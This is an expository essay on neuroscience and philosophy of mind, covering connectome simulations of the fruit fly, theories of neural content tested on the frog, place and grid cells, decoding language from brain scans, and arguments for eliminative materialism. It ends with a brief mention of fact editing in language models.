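The study shows that standard methods can produce orderly, brain-like results that explain very little, even when no data are missing. It does not show that neuroscience is bound to fail. Jonas and Kording had deliberately set aside their idea of what to look for and worked without one.

### Adding five and three

The vision scientist David Marr, working with Tomaso Poggio, distinguished three levels for understanding a system that processes information. The part of the chip that adds numbers illustrates all three.

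At the computational level, one asks what problem the system solves. This circuit receives two numbers and produces their sum.

The algorithmic level concerns how the chip represents the numbers and what steps it takes to add them. The chip uses binary digits and adds them column by column from the right, carrying as children learn to do with ordinary numbers. Each column has up to three digits to add, one from each number and perhaps a carried 1. The chip writes 1 under the column if an odd number of these are 1s, and carries 1 if at least two are. In binary, 5 is 0101 and 3 is 0011. The right-hand column contains two 1s, so the chip writes 0 and carries 1. The same happens in the next two columns. The last column contains only the carried 1, so the answer is 1000, which is 8.

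The implementation level concerns how the hardware carries out these steps. In the chip, high and low voltages stand for the digits, and small groups of transistors apply the rules for each column.

A wiring diagram describes part of the implementation. An engineer could in principle work out the rest from it, but this is far easier if they already suspect that the circuit adds. The wiring inside the chip also can't show why it is adding these particular numbers. It might be doing so to move a character across the screen, but an engineer would have to look at the program and the screen to find out.

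The levels also help to describe multiple realisation. A mechanical calculator could follow the same steps with cogs, while another machine could get the same answer by starting at five and counting up three times. Barn owls and gerbils likewise locate sounds by different mechanisms.

### Predicting when a fly will eat

Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) published the first wiring diagram of an entire adult fly brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. They mapped 139,255 neurons in a female fruit fly and the 54.5 million synapses between them. Software traced the neurons through electron-microscope images, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes, according to Mineault (2026) in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* One fly's map is a reasonable guide to other flies' brains. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares this map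 with an earlier one of part of another fly's brain and finds that strong connections are mostly the same, although the number of synapses varies a surprising amount.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a very simple simulation of 127,400 neurons. Every neuron obeys the same equation:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20

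Here *v* is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, *t* is time in milliseconds and *g* is the input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. Without input, the voltage drifts back to −52. If it reaches −45, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Each time an excitatory neuron fires, it raises *g* in the neurons it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and an inhibitory neuron lowers *g* by the same amount. The researchers adjusted only the 0.275 to make the model work, and took the other numbers from earlier research.

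When researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons in a simulation of a fly's brain, the activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The same thing happens in real flies. When the researchers randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, the activity reached that motor neuron in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

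Next they used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis if activated alone, and tested the predictions in living flies by switching on each type with light. Of the 11 types predicted to work, 10 did, as did 4 of the other 95. That makes 95% of the predictions correct, but guessing that none of the types would work would have been right 87% of the time.

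Unexpected predictions provide better evidence. Earlier research suggested that certain taste neurons attract flies to weakly salty food. The model predicted that these neurons would instead discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from accepting something very sweet, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae, one group of sensory neurons has 78 synapses onto a key neuron. The model nevertheless predicted that they would hardly activate it, and recordings from flies confirmed this.

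Of the 164 predictions Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were consistent with the experiments. Excluding the test of 106 neuron types, the figure was 84%. One neuron that the model misjudged probably relies on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Another may work by silencing a neuron that normally inhibits the feeding circuit. The model could not reproduce this because its neurons never fire without input, so there was no activity to silence.

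The wiring seems to predict far more in the fly than in the worm, but the tests were very different. Randi's team tried to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, whereas the fly predictions were mostly about whether something would happen at all, in two circuits that biologists already understood fairly well. Shiu's team knew from earlier experiments which neurons taste sugar and which motor neurons move the proboscis. Without that knowledge, the patterns of activity would have been as hard to interpret as the chip's.

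With the labels, the researchers could begin to explain feeding at all of Marr's levels. The fly's task is to accept food and water and reject what might be harmful. It seems to do this by combining evidence. At matched levels of stimulation, sugar activates 377 neurons in the model and water 391, with 250 in common, so the two tastes can reinforce each other. Bitter tastes activate almost entirely different neurons, which block the response shortly before the signal reaches the motor neurons. The researchers can name many of the cells involved, and when they silenced six that should have mattered for drinking, in five cases the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to water. This is a mechanistic explanation, and it needed the interventions and the description of the task as well as the map.

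### Realistic behaviour from the wrong brain

In September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a map of more than 166,000 neurons in a male fly, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* explains that the map covers both the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Including the cord matters for simulation because it carries signals to and from the body. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that software engineers immediately had the map playing Doom and Super Mario 64.

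The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations and found that most of those whose code he could locate do not show a complete path from sensation to movement. One virtual fly seemed to play Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music, but its maker had trained it on a single track and it made little use of what it saw. In other projects, people trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, which made the connectome "beside the point".

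In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill, Bingni Brunton and two other colleagues showed how badly such a model can mislead. They connected the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the model can't explain how either animal moves. If researchers had used a fly's wiring diagram instead, the walking would have looked like evidence that they had understood the fly.

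A model can also predict brain activity well without explaining it. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, far less than one per cent of the whole. They recorded more than 70,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then traced about 500 million synapses in the same tissue. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial neural network, trained on such recordings, that can predict how neurons will respond to kinds of images it was not trained on. This is a useful test, and much harder than fitting old data. But someone who wants to know how the cortex produces those responses now has two complicated networks to understand. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in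 mouse visual cortex*, come closer to an explanation by combining the recordings with the wiring. They found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to one another, a rule that researchers can test in other brain areas and animals.

Fan and Markram (2019), in *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, are much more optimistic about copying the brain. They argue that a sufficiently detailed digital reconstruction "in itself forms a unifying theory" of the brain's structure and function. Nobody can measure everything in a brain, so researchers would have to find principles, such as rules for which neurons connect, and use them to fill in the rest. If those principles correctly predicted what nobody had yet measured, that would be theoretical progress. But the explanation would then come from the principles rather than the reconstruction, and principles about how a brain is built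 need not include any about what it does. Jonas and Kording had a perfect copy of their chip, and it gave them a better laboratory, where they could try any experiment they could think of.

### What a perfect map would leave open

Complete data might still settle parts of several philosophical disputes. Suppose researchers had an accurate simulation of the split-brain patient DDC, who could report pictures shown on his left aloud or with either hand. They could block small movements of the eyes and face in the simulation to find out whether those movements had been passing clues from one hemisphere to the other. They could also trace every signal that still crossed between the hemispheres. But they could not determine from this whether there was one subject or two, because philosophers also disagree about what would make a single subject.

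Maps of a human and an octopus would raise a similar problem for the theory that pain is a brain state. The implementations would differ, but the two animals might still deal with injury by the same algorithm, or solve the same problem by different ones. Marr's levels make these possibilities easier to describe and test. But even perfect maps of both animals would not settle the dispute between functionalists and identity theorists over which level pain belongs to.

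## What makes a neuron's activity about something

The researchers who simulated a fly's brain started with neurons they already knew responded to sugar. Calling such a neuron a sugar sensor goes beyond describing its connections, because it specifies what the neuron's activity is about. Philosophers call this the content of a mental or neural state. The belief that there is milk in the fridge has content, and the activity of a taste neuron may have content too.

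Content is a puzzle for physicalists because a state that has it can be mistaken. The belief that there is milk in the fridge is false if someone finished the milk this morning. Most physical things can't be false. A tree usually grows one ring a year, and if a drought gives it an extra ring, a person who counts the rings may get its age wrong, but the tree has made no mistake. A brain is a physical thing too, yet some of its states seem to be mistaken without anyone misreading them. A physicalist has to explain what makes a state about one thing rather than another, and what makes it mistaken, without relying on an interpreter who already has thoughts.

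### The frog's bug detectors

Philosophers have tested most of their theories of content on the frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve. They placed each frog facing the inside of a metal bowl and moved small objects across it with a magnet on the other side. Earlier physiologists had mostly used spots of light, but Lettvin's group also tried things that a frog would want to eat or escape from.

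They found four main kinds of fibre. One responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming. The fourth kind, which they called convexity detectors, responds to small dark objects. Each of these detectors covers a patch of the scene. It did not respond when a dark square wider than its patch moved in with a straight edge first, but it responded well when a corner came first. It also did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but stopped responding when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

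Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". Even if one sets aside the objection that only a whole frog can perceive anything, the name goes beyond the recordings. A frog will starve surrounded by motionless food, and it will leap at any small thing that moves like an insect. The fibres respond to flies, but also to whatever looks enough like one. Their activity might therefore mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or just that there is a small dark moving thing. These readings disagree about when the activity is mistaken:

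| Cause of the firing | If it means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A bit of meat on a thread | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| An inedible pellet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
| An electrode, with nothing in view | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

All three readings fit everything that Lettvin's group measured.

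### Why correlation leaves no room for error

The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever it reliably goes with. Red spots on a face carry the information that someone has measles, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because the measles virus causes them. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske gave a strict definition of information in this sense. A signal *r* carries the information that something is *F* only if the signal makes it certain:

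P(*F* | *r*) = 1

Suppose that one of the frog's fibres fires 1,000 times: 950 times at flies, 30 times at other edible insects and 20 times at drifting seeds. When the fibre fires, the probability of a fly is 0.95, the probability of food is 0.98 and the probability of a small dark moving thing is 1. On this definition, the firing therefore carries the information that a small dark moving thing is present, but not that a fly or food is. A frog that snaps at a seed has made no mistake about what is in front of it, and it never could, because the definition doesn't allow information to be false.

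Lowering the required probability to 0.95 would allow for errors, but all three readings would then qualify. The content would also depend on the pond, since a frog that moved to one with more seeds would stop having states about flies. If content is whatever causes a state, each apparent error adds another cause to the content, and the firing means "fly or beetle or seed or pellet". Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

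By 1988 Dretske also required that the state have the function of carrying the information. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, so a needle stuck at "full" is wrong when the tank is empty. The gauge got that function from its designers, but nobody designed the frog, so its neurons must get any function they have from another source.

### What natural selection can supply

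Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both looked to natural selection for the missing function. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping it. A heart that stops still has this function but fails to perform it. If neural states have functions in the same sense, they can also fail to perform them, which gives physicalists a standard of correctness that doesn't require a designer.

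Millikan asks what the rest of the animal does with the signal. A frog uses it to aim its tongue, and this helped the frog's ancestors only when the tongue brought back something nourishing. On her view the signal means roughly "food here". It can mean this even if most signals are false alarms, just as a beaver's tail slap signals danger though usually there is none. Her theory solves the problem that defeated the correlation theory, because content does not depend on how often the signal is right.

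Neander asks instead what the detector itself evolved to respond to. No cell in an eye can respond to nourishment, and biologists explain how these cells work in terms of size, contrast and movement. She thinks the content is closer to "small dark moving thing", so a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. Errors happen when the system malfunctions. Neander's own example was the toad. Jörg-Peter Ewert had produced such malfunctions in toads by damaging a brain area that normally restrains prey-catching, and the toads then snapped at large moving objects that a healthy toad would avoid.

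Fodor replied that natural selection cannot determine which of these descriptions is correct. Where nearly all small dark moving things are flies, a frog that catches one catches the other, and its offspring do equally well whichever way we describe its prey. Millikan and Neander can both answer that the two properties played different causal roles, since the flies fed the frogs by being nourishing and triggered the cells by being small and dark. But this only explains why there are two good candidates, without showing which is correct.

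The frog may have one state that is about a small dark moving thing and another that is about food. When Lettvin and colleagues recorded from cells deeper in the tectum, the part of the frog's brain where the optic fibres end, none behaved remotely like the fibres. These cells can receive input from all four kinds of fibre at once. The activity of one kind of fibre could reasonably be said to be about a small dark moving thing, and some later state, which launches the tongue, to be about food. Lettvin's frogs lay still under a damp cloth, so the recordings do not show which activity launches the tongue. Further experiments could show this, but they would support a conclusion about content only if we also assume that a state is about whatever it has the function of responding to, or of helping the animal to get.

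If that premise is true, a perfect copy of a frog, assembled by pure chance when lightning struck a swamp, would have brain activity that was about nothing. The copy would catch flies as well as any other frog, but it would have no ancestors, so none of its parts would have an evolved function. Millikan accepts this. People who find it absurd can define a part's function by what it now contributes to the whole animal, as the philosopher Robert Cummins did. But malfunction is then harder to explain, because a part that has stopped contributing would seem to have lost its function rather than failed at it.

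### Content as a position in a space

Paul Churchland proposed instead that a state gets its content from its relations to other states. His best example is colour. On one popular theory, the visual system encodes colour in three channels, which contrast red with green, yellow with blue, and black with white. The activity of the channels at any moment can be plotted as a point in a three-dimensional space, with one dimension for each channel. Orange is low on the first two dimensions and in the middle on the third. Pink is low on the first, in the middle on the second and high on the third. Similar colours lie close together, and Churchland held that a point stands for orange because of its place among all the others.

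Unlike the other theories, this one accounts for why an animal that detected orange but had no states for other colours would hardly be seeing orange as people do. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that the arrangement of points can't alone explain why the space is about colours and not boxes. Boxes also vary along three dimensions, in height, width and depth. The obvious reply is that the space's channels receive signals from cells in the eye that respond to light. But then the cause of the activity fixes the content, as on Dretske's theory, and the question of error returns.

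The same difficulty arises with the frog. The activity of its four kinds of fibre can be plotted as a point in a four-dimensional space. A fly would produce strong activity in the convexity detectors and little in the dimming detectors, and a heron's shadow would do the reverse. The space explains why a frog might confuse a fly with a pellet and would not confuse either with a heron. But a fly and a pellet of the same size occupy the same point, so nothing in the space makes it a mistake to treat the pellet as a fly.

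Kathleen Akins, also a neurophilosopher, doubted that the function of the senses is to track outside properties at all. She argued in 1996 that heat sensors in the skin, unlike a thermometer, do not measure temperature faithfully. She called their responses "narcissistic" because they depend on how a change in temperature matters to the animal's body. Lettvin's fibres seem rather similar, since they hardly respond to small objects that are lighter than their background. If Akins is right, searching for the one outside property that each sensory cell stands for is a poor way to begin a theory of content.

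### Cells that fire in one place

The best example of neural activity that is about something comes from cells much further from the senses. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* describes how John O'Keefe and colleagues recorded from a rat's hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. They found cells that fired only when the rat was in a particular part of a platform, and other cells fired when it moved elsewhere. O'Keefe suggested that the activity of these "place cells" alone could reveal where a rat was. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Researchers think that grid cells help an animal keep track of its position by adding up its own movements.

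In darkness this process makes errors that an experimenter can measure. Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025), in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, trained mice to leave a home base, find a lever in an unpredictable place, press it and return home for food. When the mice did this in the dark, the direction encoded by their grid cells gradually drifted from their true direction, and drifted further on longer searches. *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments* reports a drift that grew with the square root of the distance travelled, as one would expect if many small random errors were adding up.

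The drift predicted which way Peng's mice headed home, even when the researchers measured it during the search, before the mice had turned back. The journey home therefore can't have caused the drift. If the activity is about direction, the explanation is simple. The mouse's internal sense of direction was off to one side, so the mouse went to that side. The frog's fibre had no comparable error that everyone could agree on.

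Peng and colleagues also found that what the grid cells tracked changed within seconds. While a mouse was searching, their activity depended on its position in the room. After it reached the lever, their activity depended mainly on its position relative to the lever. The cells therefore can't each be matched to one fixed set of places.

### Switching on a place

All of this evidence is still correlational. A place cell that fires where a mouse gets sugar might be responding to a smell, or to the mouse slowing down, and the rest of the brain might not use the cell's activity. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, tested this by making place cells fire in the wrong place. Their mice ran along a two-metre virtual track and had to stop and lick in a reward zone to get sugar water. After recording which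 cells fired where, the team used light to activate chosen cells whenever the mouse reached the middle of the track, before the reward zone.

When the researchers activated cells that normally fired in the reward zone, the mice licked more, as if they were already there. In an average session, about 15 of the roughly 600 cells the team could see responded to the light. Licking tended to increase more when more of these cells responded. The mice did not lick more when the team activated a larger number of cells that were not place cells, so a general burst of neural activity can't explain the result.

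Results from another group of cells count against the idea that the reward-zone cells were about sugar, or were part of a command to lick. When the team activated cells that normally fired near the start, the mice did not lick more. They spent more time beyond the reward zone than before, as one would expect if they had underestimated how far they had come. Activating the reward-zone cells had instead made mice behave as if they were further along than they were. It is hard to explain both effects without mentioning places.

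Recordings show only what a neuron's activity correlates with, whereas silencing cells shows whether the rest of the brain uses that activity, and what for. *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* describes how researchers suppressed activity in part of the hippocampus while animals were choosing where to go. The animals needed this activity when they had to use the layout of their surroundings, but not when they could rely on directions relative to their own bodies. Such evidence bears directly on Millikan's theory, because she holds that a signal's content depends on how the rest of the animal uses it.

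A place cell can also be active when the animal is not in the place the cell represents. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface* (2023), Lai, Tanaka and colleagues recorded place cells while rats ran on a treadmill through a virtual arena, and trained a computer program to work out each rat's location from the cells' activity. They then disconnected the treadmill, so that a rat could move through the arena only by producing the pattern of activity for the place it wanted to reach. Three of four rats managed this within a few sessions. They took about 15 seconds to reach a goal, compared with 7 on foot, partly because of delays in the equipment. In a second task, the rats used the same patterns to steer an object to a goal while they stayed put.

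The correlation theory explains this poorly. A rat in the middle of the arena produced the pattern for a far corner without being mistaken about where it was. The activity seems to have worked more like a wish or a plan, which is about something that is not yet the case. The rats needed little training, and the patterns matched those from their real visits. This suggests that they were using a map they already had, though they may have learned only that certain patterns bring rewards.

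### Reading words and pictures from scans

Researchers can now do something similar with people, though they mostly have to record from outside the skull. In 2008 Kendrick Kay and colleagues scanned two people with fMRI while they looked at photographs. They could tell from the scans which of 120 new photographs someone was looking at, 92% of the time for one person and 72% for the other. Guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time.

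In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues decoded continuous language from brain scans. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in a scanner, and the team used the scans to build a model that predicted each person's brain activity from the meaning of the words. To decode a new scan, a language model proposed several ways the story might continue. The program used the first model to predict the brain activity for each continuation, kept the continuations whose predicted activity best matched the scan, and repeated the process for the next few words. In *The Capacity of Thought*, Marhoefer and Pinero (2026) describe this general approach as historically the most successful.

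The output captured the gist of a story but rarely the exact words. When someone heard a speaker say that she did not have her driver's licence yet, the program produced a sentence about a woman who had not even started learning to drive. By one measure of similarity in meaning, the output was better than chance for 72% to 82% of the story, depending on the person. The program also worked to some extent when people imagined telling a story, but they could block it by silently counting or naming animals. The fluent English came from the language model, so it exaggerates how much came from the brain.

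More recent work has decoded other kinds of content and used other types of brain recording. *Mind captioning* (2025) describes an attempt to turn fMRI scans into written descriptions of what people saw or recalled, including how the people and objects in a scene were interacting. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* reports decoding single words with MEG. When the word was "night", the program's top five predictions were "night", "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed". *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026) describes a way to decode the meaning of speech from MEG without matching the recording to each word. Producing continuous text from EEG is still "extremely challenging", according to *Beyond Parallel Tracking* (2026).

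A program can accurately decode text from brain activity without finding thoughts. In 2025 Jarod Lévy and colleagues at Meta recorded the brain activity of 35 people while they typed sentences from memory. With MEG, their program got 32% of the characters wrong on average, and 19% for the best participants. With EEG it got 67% wrong. Many of the wrong letters were near the right ones on the keyboard, so the program was evidently relying in part on signals that moved the fingers, and it could recover a sentence about a cat without finding any brain activity that was about a cat.

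### Information the brain may not use

In 2019 J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein named the assumption behind many such studies the "decoder's dictum". According to the dictum, if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argued that the dictum is false. A decoding program will use any difference in activity between conditions, whether or not the rest of the brain can use it.

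Everything a person sees with one eye depends on signals in that eye's optic nerve, so a powerful enough program could use those signals to work out whether the person was looking at a face. This would not show that the optic nerve represents faces. Later parts of the brain have to do a lot of processing to tell a face from other objects, and the program would be doing that processing instead.

The stimulus a cell responds to best can also mislead us about the cell's function. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond best to edges, and many people concluded that the cells' function was to detect edges. In 1988 Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained an artificial neural network to judge the curvature of surfaces from their shading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some units came to respond best to edges, although detecting edges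 did not seem to be their function.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein recommend checking whether decoded patterns also predict behaviour. If a program can barely tell from someone's brain activity that a picture shows an animal, for example, the person should also be slower to say so. A match like this makes it more likely that the brain uses the same information as the program, though something else, such as a blurry picture, could affect both the program and the person. Robinson's method avoids that problem by changing the brain activity while keeping the scene the same, but nobody can yet do this in people for the patterns of activity behind a sentence.

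### Do neuroscientists need the idea of representation?

Neuroscientists often write that brain activity represents things. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), Favela and Machery tried to find out what researchers mean by this. They described imaginary experiments to researchers and analysed answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. In a typical case, part of the brain became active when people saw faces. Participants rated how far they agreed that this activity "responds to" faces, "processes" them, "carries information" about them, "represents" them, and so on.

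A large majority of respondents said towards the end of the survey that cognition involves representations. Yet when the neuroscientists and psychologists considered a particular case, their average answer on "represents" was close to "neither agree nor disagree". They agreed much more with "responds to" and "processes". Adding that the brain area was part of a wider network for recognising faces made no detectable difference to whether they called its activity a representation, although on Millikan's theory, how the rest of the brain uses a signal should matter a great deal.

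In another case, a brain area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were on average unwilling to say that it had misrepresented the house. Philosophers were less reluctant. The scientists had some reason for caution, since one stray response might just be noise. But philosophers generally agree that a representation must be able to misrepresent, and many scientists who use the word do not seem to have this in mind.

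Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is unclear and suggest reforming it or dropping it. In their *Precis*, they also consider living with the vagueness, as biologists do with "gene". Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, think that this kind of ambiguity is a sign of a science in progress. But the neuroscientist John Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go*, calls tolerating so much imprecision "a sad fate for a concept as deep and important as representation".

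Some philosophers, including Anthony Chemero, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, would go further and explain much or all of what brains do without representations. The frog is a good example for their view. Light from a moving object reaches the eye, certain fibres fire, the tectum responds and the tongue shoots out. Someone who knew each step could predict every snap without deciding whether the fibres mean "fly" or "food". If content adds nothing to explanations like this one, neuroscientists could eliminate it as chemists eliminated phlogiston. That would remove one way of explaining how a brain could have beliefs, though it would not immediately show that people have none.

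Their case is weaker for Peng's mice. Even the minimal description, that the grid pattern rotated and the mouse then ran in a direction that was wrong by a similar angle, relies on a comparison with the real position of the mouse's home. The mouse could not see its home, which had no effect on it in the dark. To explain why the mouse missed its home, and why it would have arrived if the pattern had not rotated, one has to compare the activity with the layout of the room. Calling that activity a representation of direction helps explain what the mouse did. Calling activity a representation explains much less when a brain area merely becomes active as someone sees a face, and the scientists in the survey had good reason to hesitate over that case.

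## Belief and the argument that everyday psychology is false

Even if neuroscientists stopped describing brain activity as representation, people would go on explaining one another's actions by what they believe and want. They might say, for example, that a woman took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. Eliminative materialism is the view that folk psychology is badly mistaken about what goes on inside people, and that there are therefore no beliefs or desires. The philosopher William Lycan notes that nobody accepts this view without qualification, although Paul and Patricia Churchland, among others, have endorsed it as a good bet.

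### A theory with a poor record

Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, so it could turn out to be false.
2. It explains little or nothing about sleep, learning, mental illness and many other things that minds do.
3. It has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks.
4. It does not fit with neuroscience or the other sciences that bear on human behaviour.
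5. A theory with such a record is probably false, and scientists will probably replace its categories instead of finding something in the brain that matches them.
6. There are therefore probably no such things as beliefs and desires.

In places he is more careful than this. After going through the evidence, he says only that folk psychology is a "serious candidate for outright elimination".

He supports the first premise by arguing that explaining behaviour takes general laws, and that people rely on many such laws without stating them. For example, if someone wants *p*, believes that *q* would bring about *p*, and is able to bring about *q*, they will bring about *q* unless they have conflicting desires or prefer another way of getting *p*. He compares this with the law that a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. The physical law holds for any numbers put in place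 of *m* and *f*, just as the psychological law holds for any propositions put in place of *p* and *q*. (This is why philosophers call beliefs, desires, hopes and fears propositional attitudes.) The fact that people seem to find beliefs when they look inward does not show that they need no theory, since people once thought they could see the heavens turn around them every day.

He then lists folk psychology's failures. It can explain why an outfielder runs for the ball, but not how he gets to the right place in time. Learning is the worst case, because infants and animals learn much without language, and storing and handling beliefs is itself a skill that a child has to acquire. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, and have since had to restrict such explanations to humans and the higher animals. He thinks we are hardly better at explaining even their behaviour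 than Sophocles was.

The second premise gives only limited support to the claim that folk psychology is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied in 1985 that a theory can be incomplete without being false. Failing to explain sleep does not make economics false. They and others also reject the charge of stagnation, because folk psychology has inspired a good deal of scientific research. In 1983, for example, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy who leaves his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another. Three-year-olds mostly said that he would look where the chocolate now was, while most six-year-olds knew that he would look where he had left it. This finding adds to what Sophocles knew about the mind, and it is hard to describe without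 mentioning beliefs.

The fourth premise is about reduction. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* compares folk psychology with classical genetics, which does not reduce to molecular genetics but should not be eliminated for that reason. Fodor would add that we should expect reduction to fail if the same mental state can have many physical bases. Paul Churchland replies that this defense would protect any bad theory. Alchemists believed that a spirit they called mercury made metals shiny and able to melt. When chemists found no such spirit, an alchemist could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" was a functional state, which many different substances could be in, and that chemistry therefore had no bearing on it. Churchland is right, so being abstract is not enough to justify keeping folk psychology. But a failure to match neuroscience does not show that it is false either. Judging it requires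 looking at how well its categories explain what they are meant to explain.

The first premise has critics too. Some psychologists and philosophers think that people predict each other by simulation, imagining themselves in the other person's position and seeing what they would decide. If so, they might not be using a theory. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, point out that "folk psychology" can mean either a body of information in people's heads that they use to predict each other, or a theory implicit in the way they talk. If nobody has the first kind of theory, it cannot be false. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that eliminativists need only a concept of belief that nothing real satisfies. The concept of a cherub, for example, is not part of any scientific theory, but nothing real satisfies it.

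Other critics say that folk psychology describes how a rational person ought to think, so no discovery about how people actually think could refute it. Paul Churchland replies that its laws use logical relations between propositions just as the gas law, which is not normative, uses arithmetical relations between numbers. But a man who believes that the shop closes at five and that it is now six, and sets off for it anyway, has made a mistake, while a gas that departs from the gas law at high pressure has not. This difference does not guarantee that beliefs exist, because we could judge whatever replaced them by its own standards.

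### Sixteen sentences in one network

A second argument depends on a more specific claim about what beliefs are like. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon 1990) gives the example of Inspector Clouseau, who believes that the village hotel has closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. The butler says that he spent the night at the hotel and came back on the morning train, and Clouseau concludes that he is lying. Clouseau may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Ramsey, Stich and Garon say that folk psychology assumes that one of these answers is correct. On their reading, it treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own content, that can have effects one at a time. It also assumes that people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time, as when a man wakes from a nap and has forgotten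 only that his car keys are in the refrigerator.

Courts make the same assumption. In 1989 the US Supreme Court considered the case of Ann Hopkins, whom the accounting firm Price Waterhouse had turned down for partnership. Some partners disliked how she treated staff, and some thought her insufficiently feminine. The outcome depended partly on whether the firm would have made the same decision without the second reason.

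Ramsey and his co-authors then built a system that stores information in a very different way. They trained a small artificial neural network to judge whether sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. They coded each sentence as 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. These are three of the sentences:

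| Sentence | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 00111100 | 0 (false) |

Each hidden unit multiplies every input digit by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds the results and a fixed number of its own, and converts the total into a level of activity. The output unit does the same with the activity of the four hidden units. During training, a standard procedure repeatedly adjusted the weights to reduce errors, until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network could then also classify sentences it had not been trained on, correctly marking "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false.

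The belief that dogs have fur is hard to identify with anything in this network. The sentence sets the four hidden units to 21, 75, 73 and 12, but they have those values only while it is the input, and people go on believing things when they are not thinking about them. The weights are permanent, but each one contributes to many different answers. When the researchers trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", it differed from the first in many places, not just by an added piece.

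A belief might instead be the network's lasting disposition to give the right answer when asked. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the same weights underlie all of these dispositions, so it makes no sense to say that one took part in an inference and another did not. If Clouseau's memory worked like this, nobody could say whether he had used his belief about the hotel or the one about the train.

They claim only that if human memory works this way, the existence of beliefs is in serious doubt. They also admit that discovering a hidden way in which such networks store each sentence separately would seriously undermine their argument.

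Later work on language models gives some support to both sides. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed single facts in a model by altering the weights in one layer. After one such edit, the model wrote as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, and most of its other answers stayed the same. So information spread over many weights can still be changed roughly one fact at a time. But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that methods for locating a fact in a model were little help in choosing which layer to edit, so changing a fact by editing one layer does not show that the fact was stored there.

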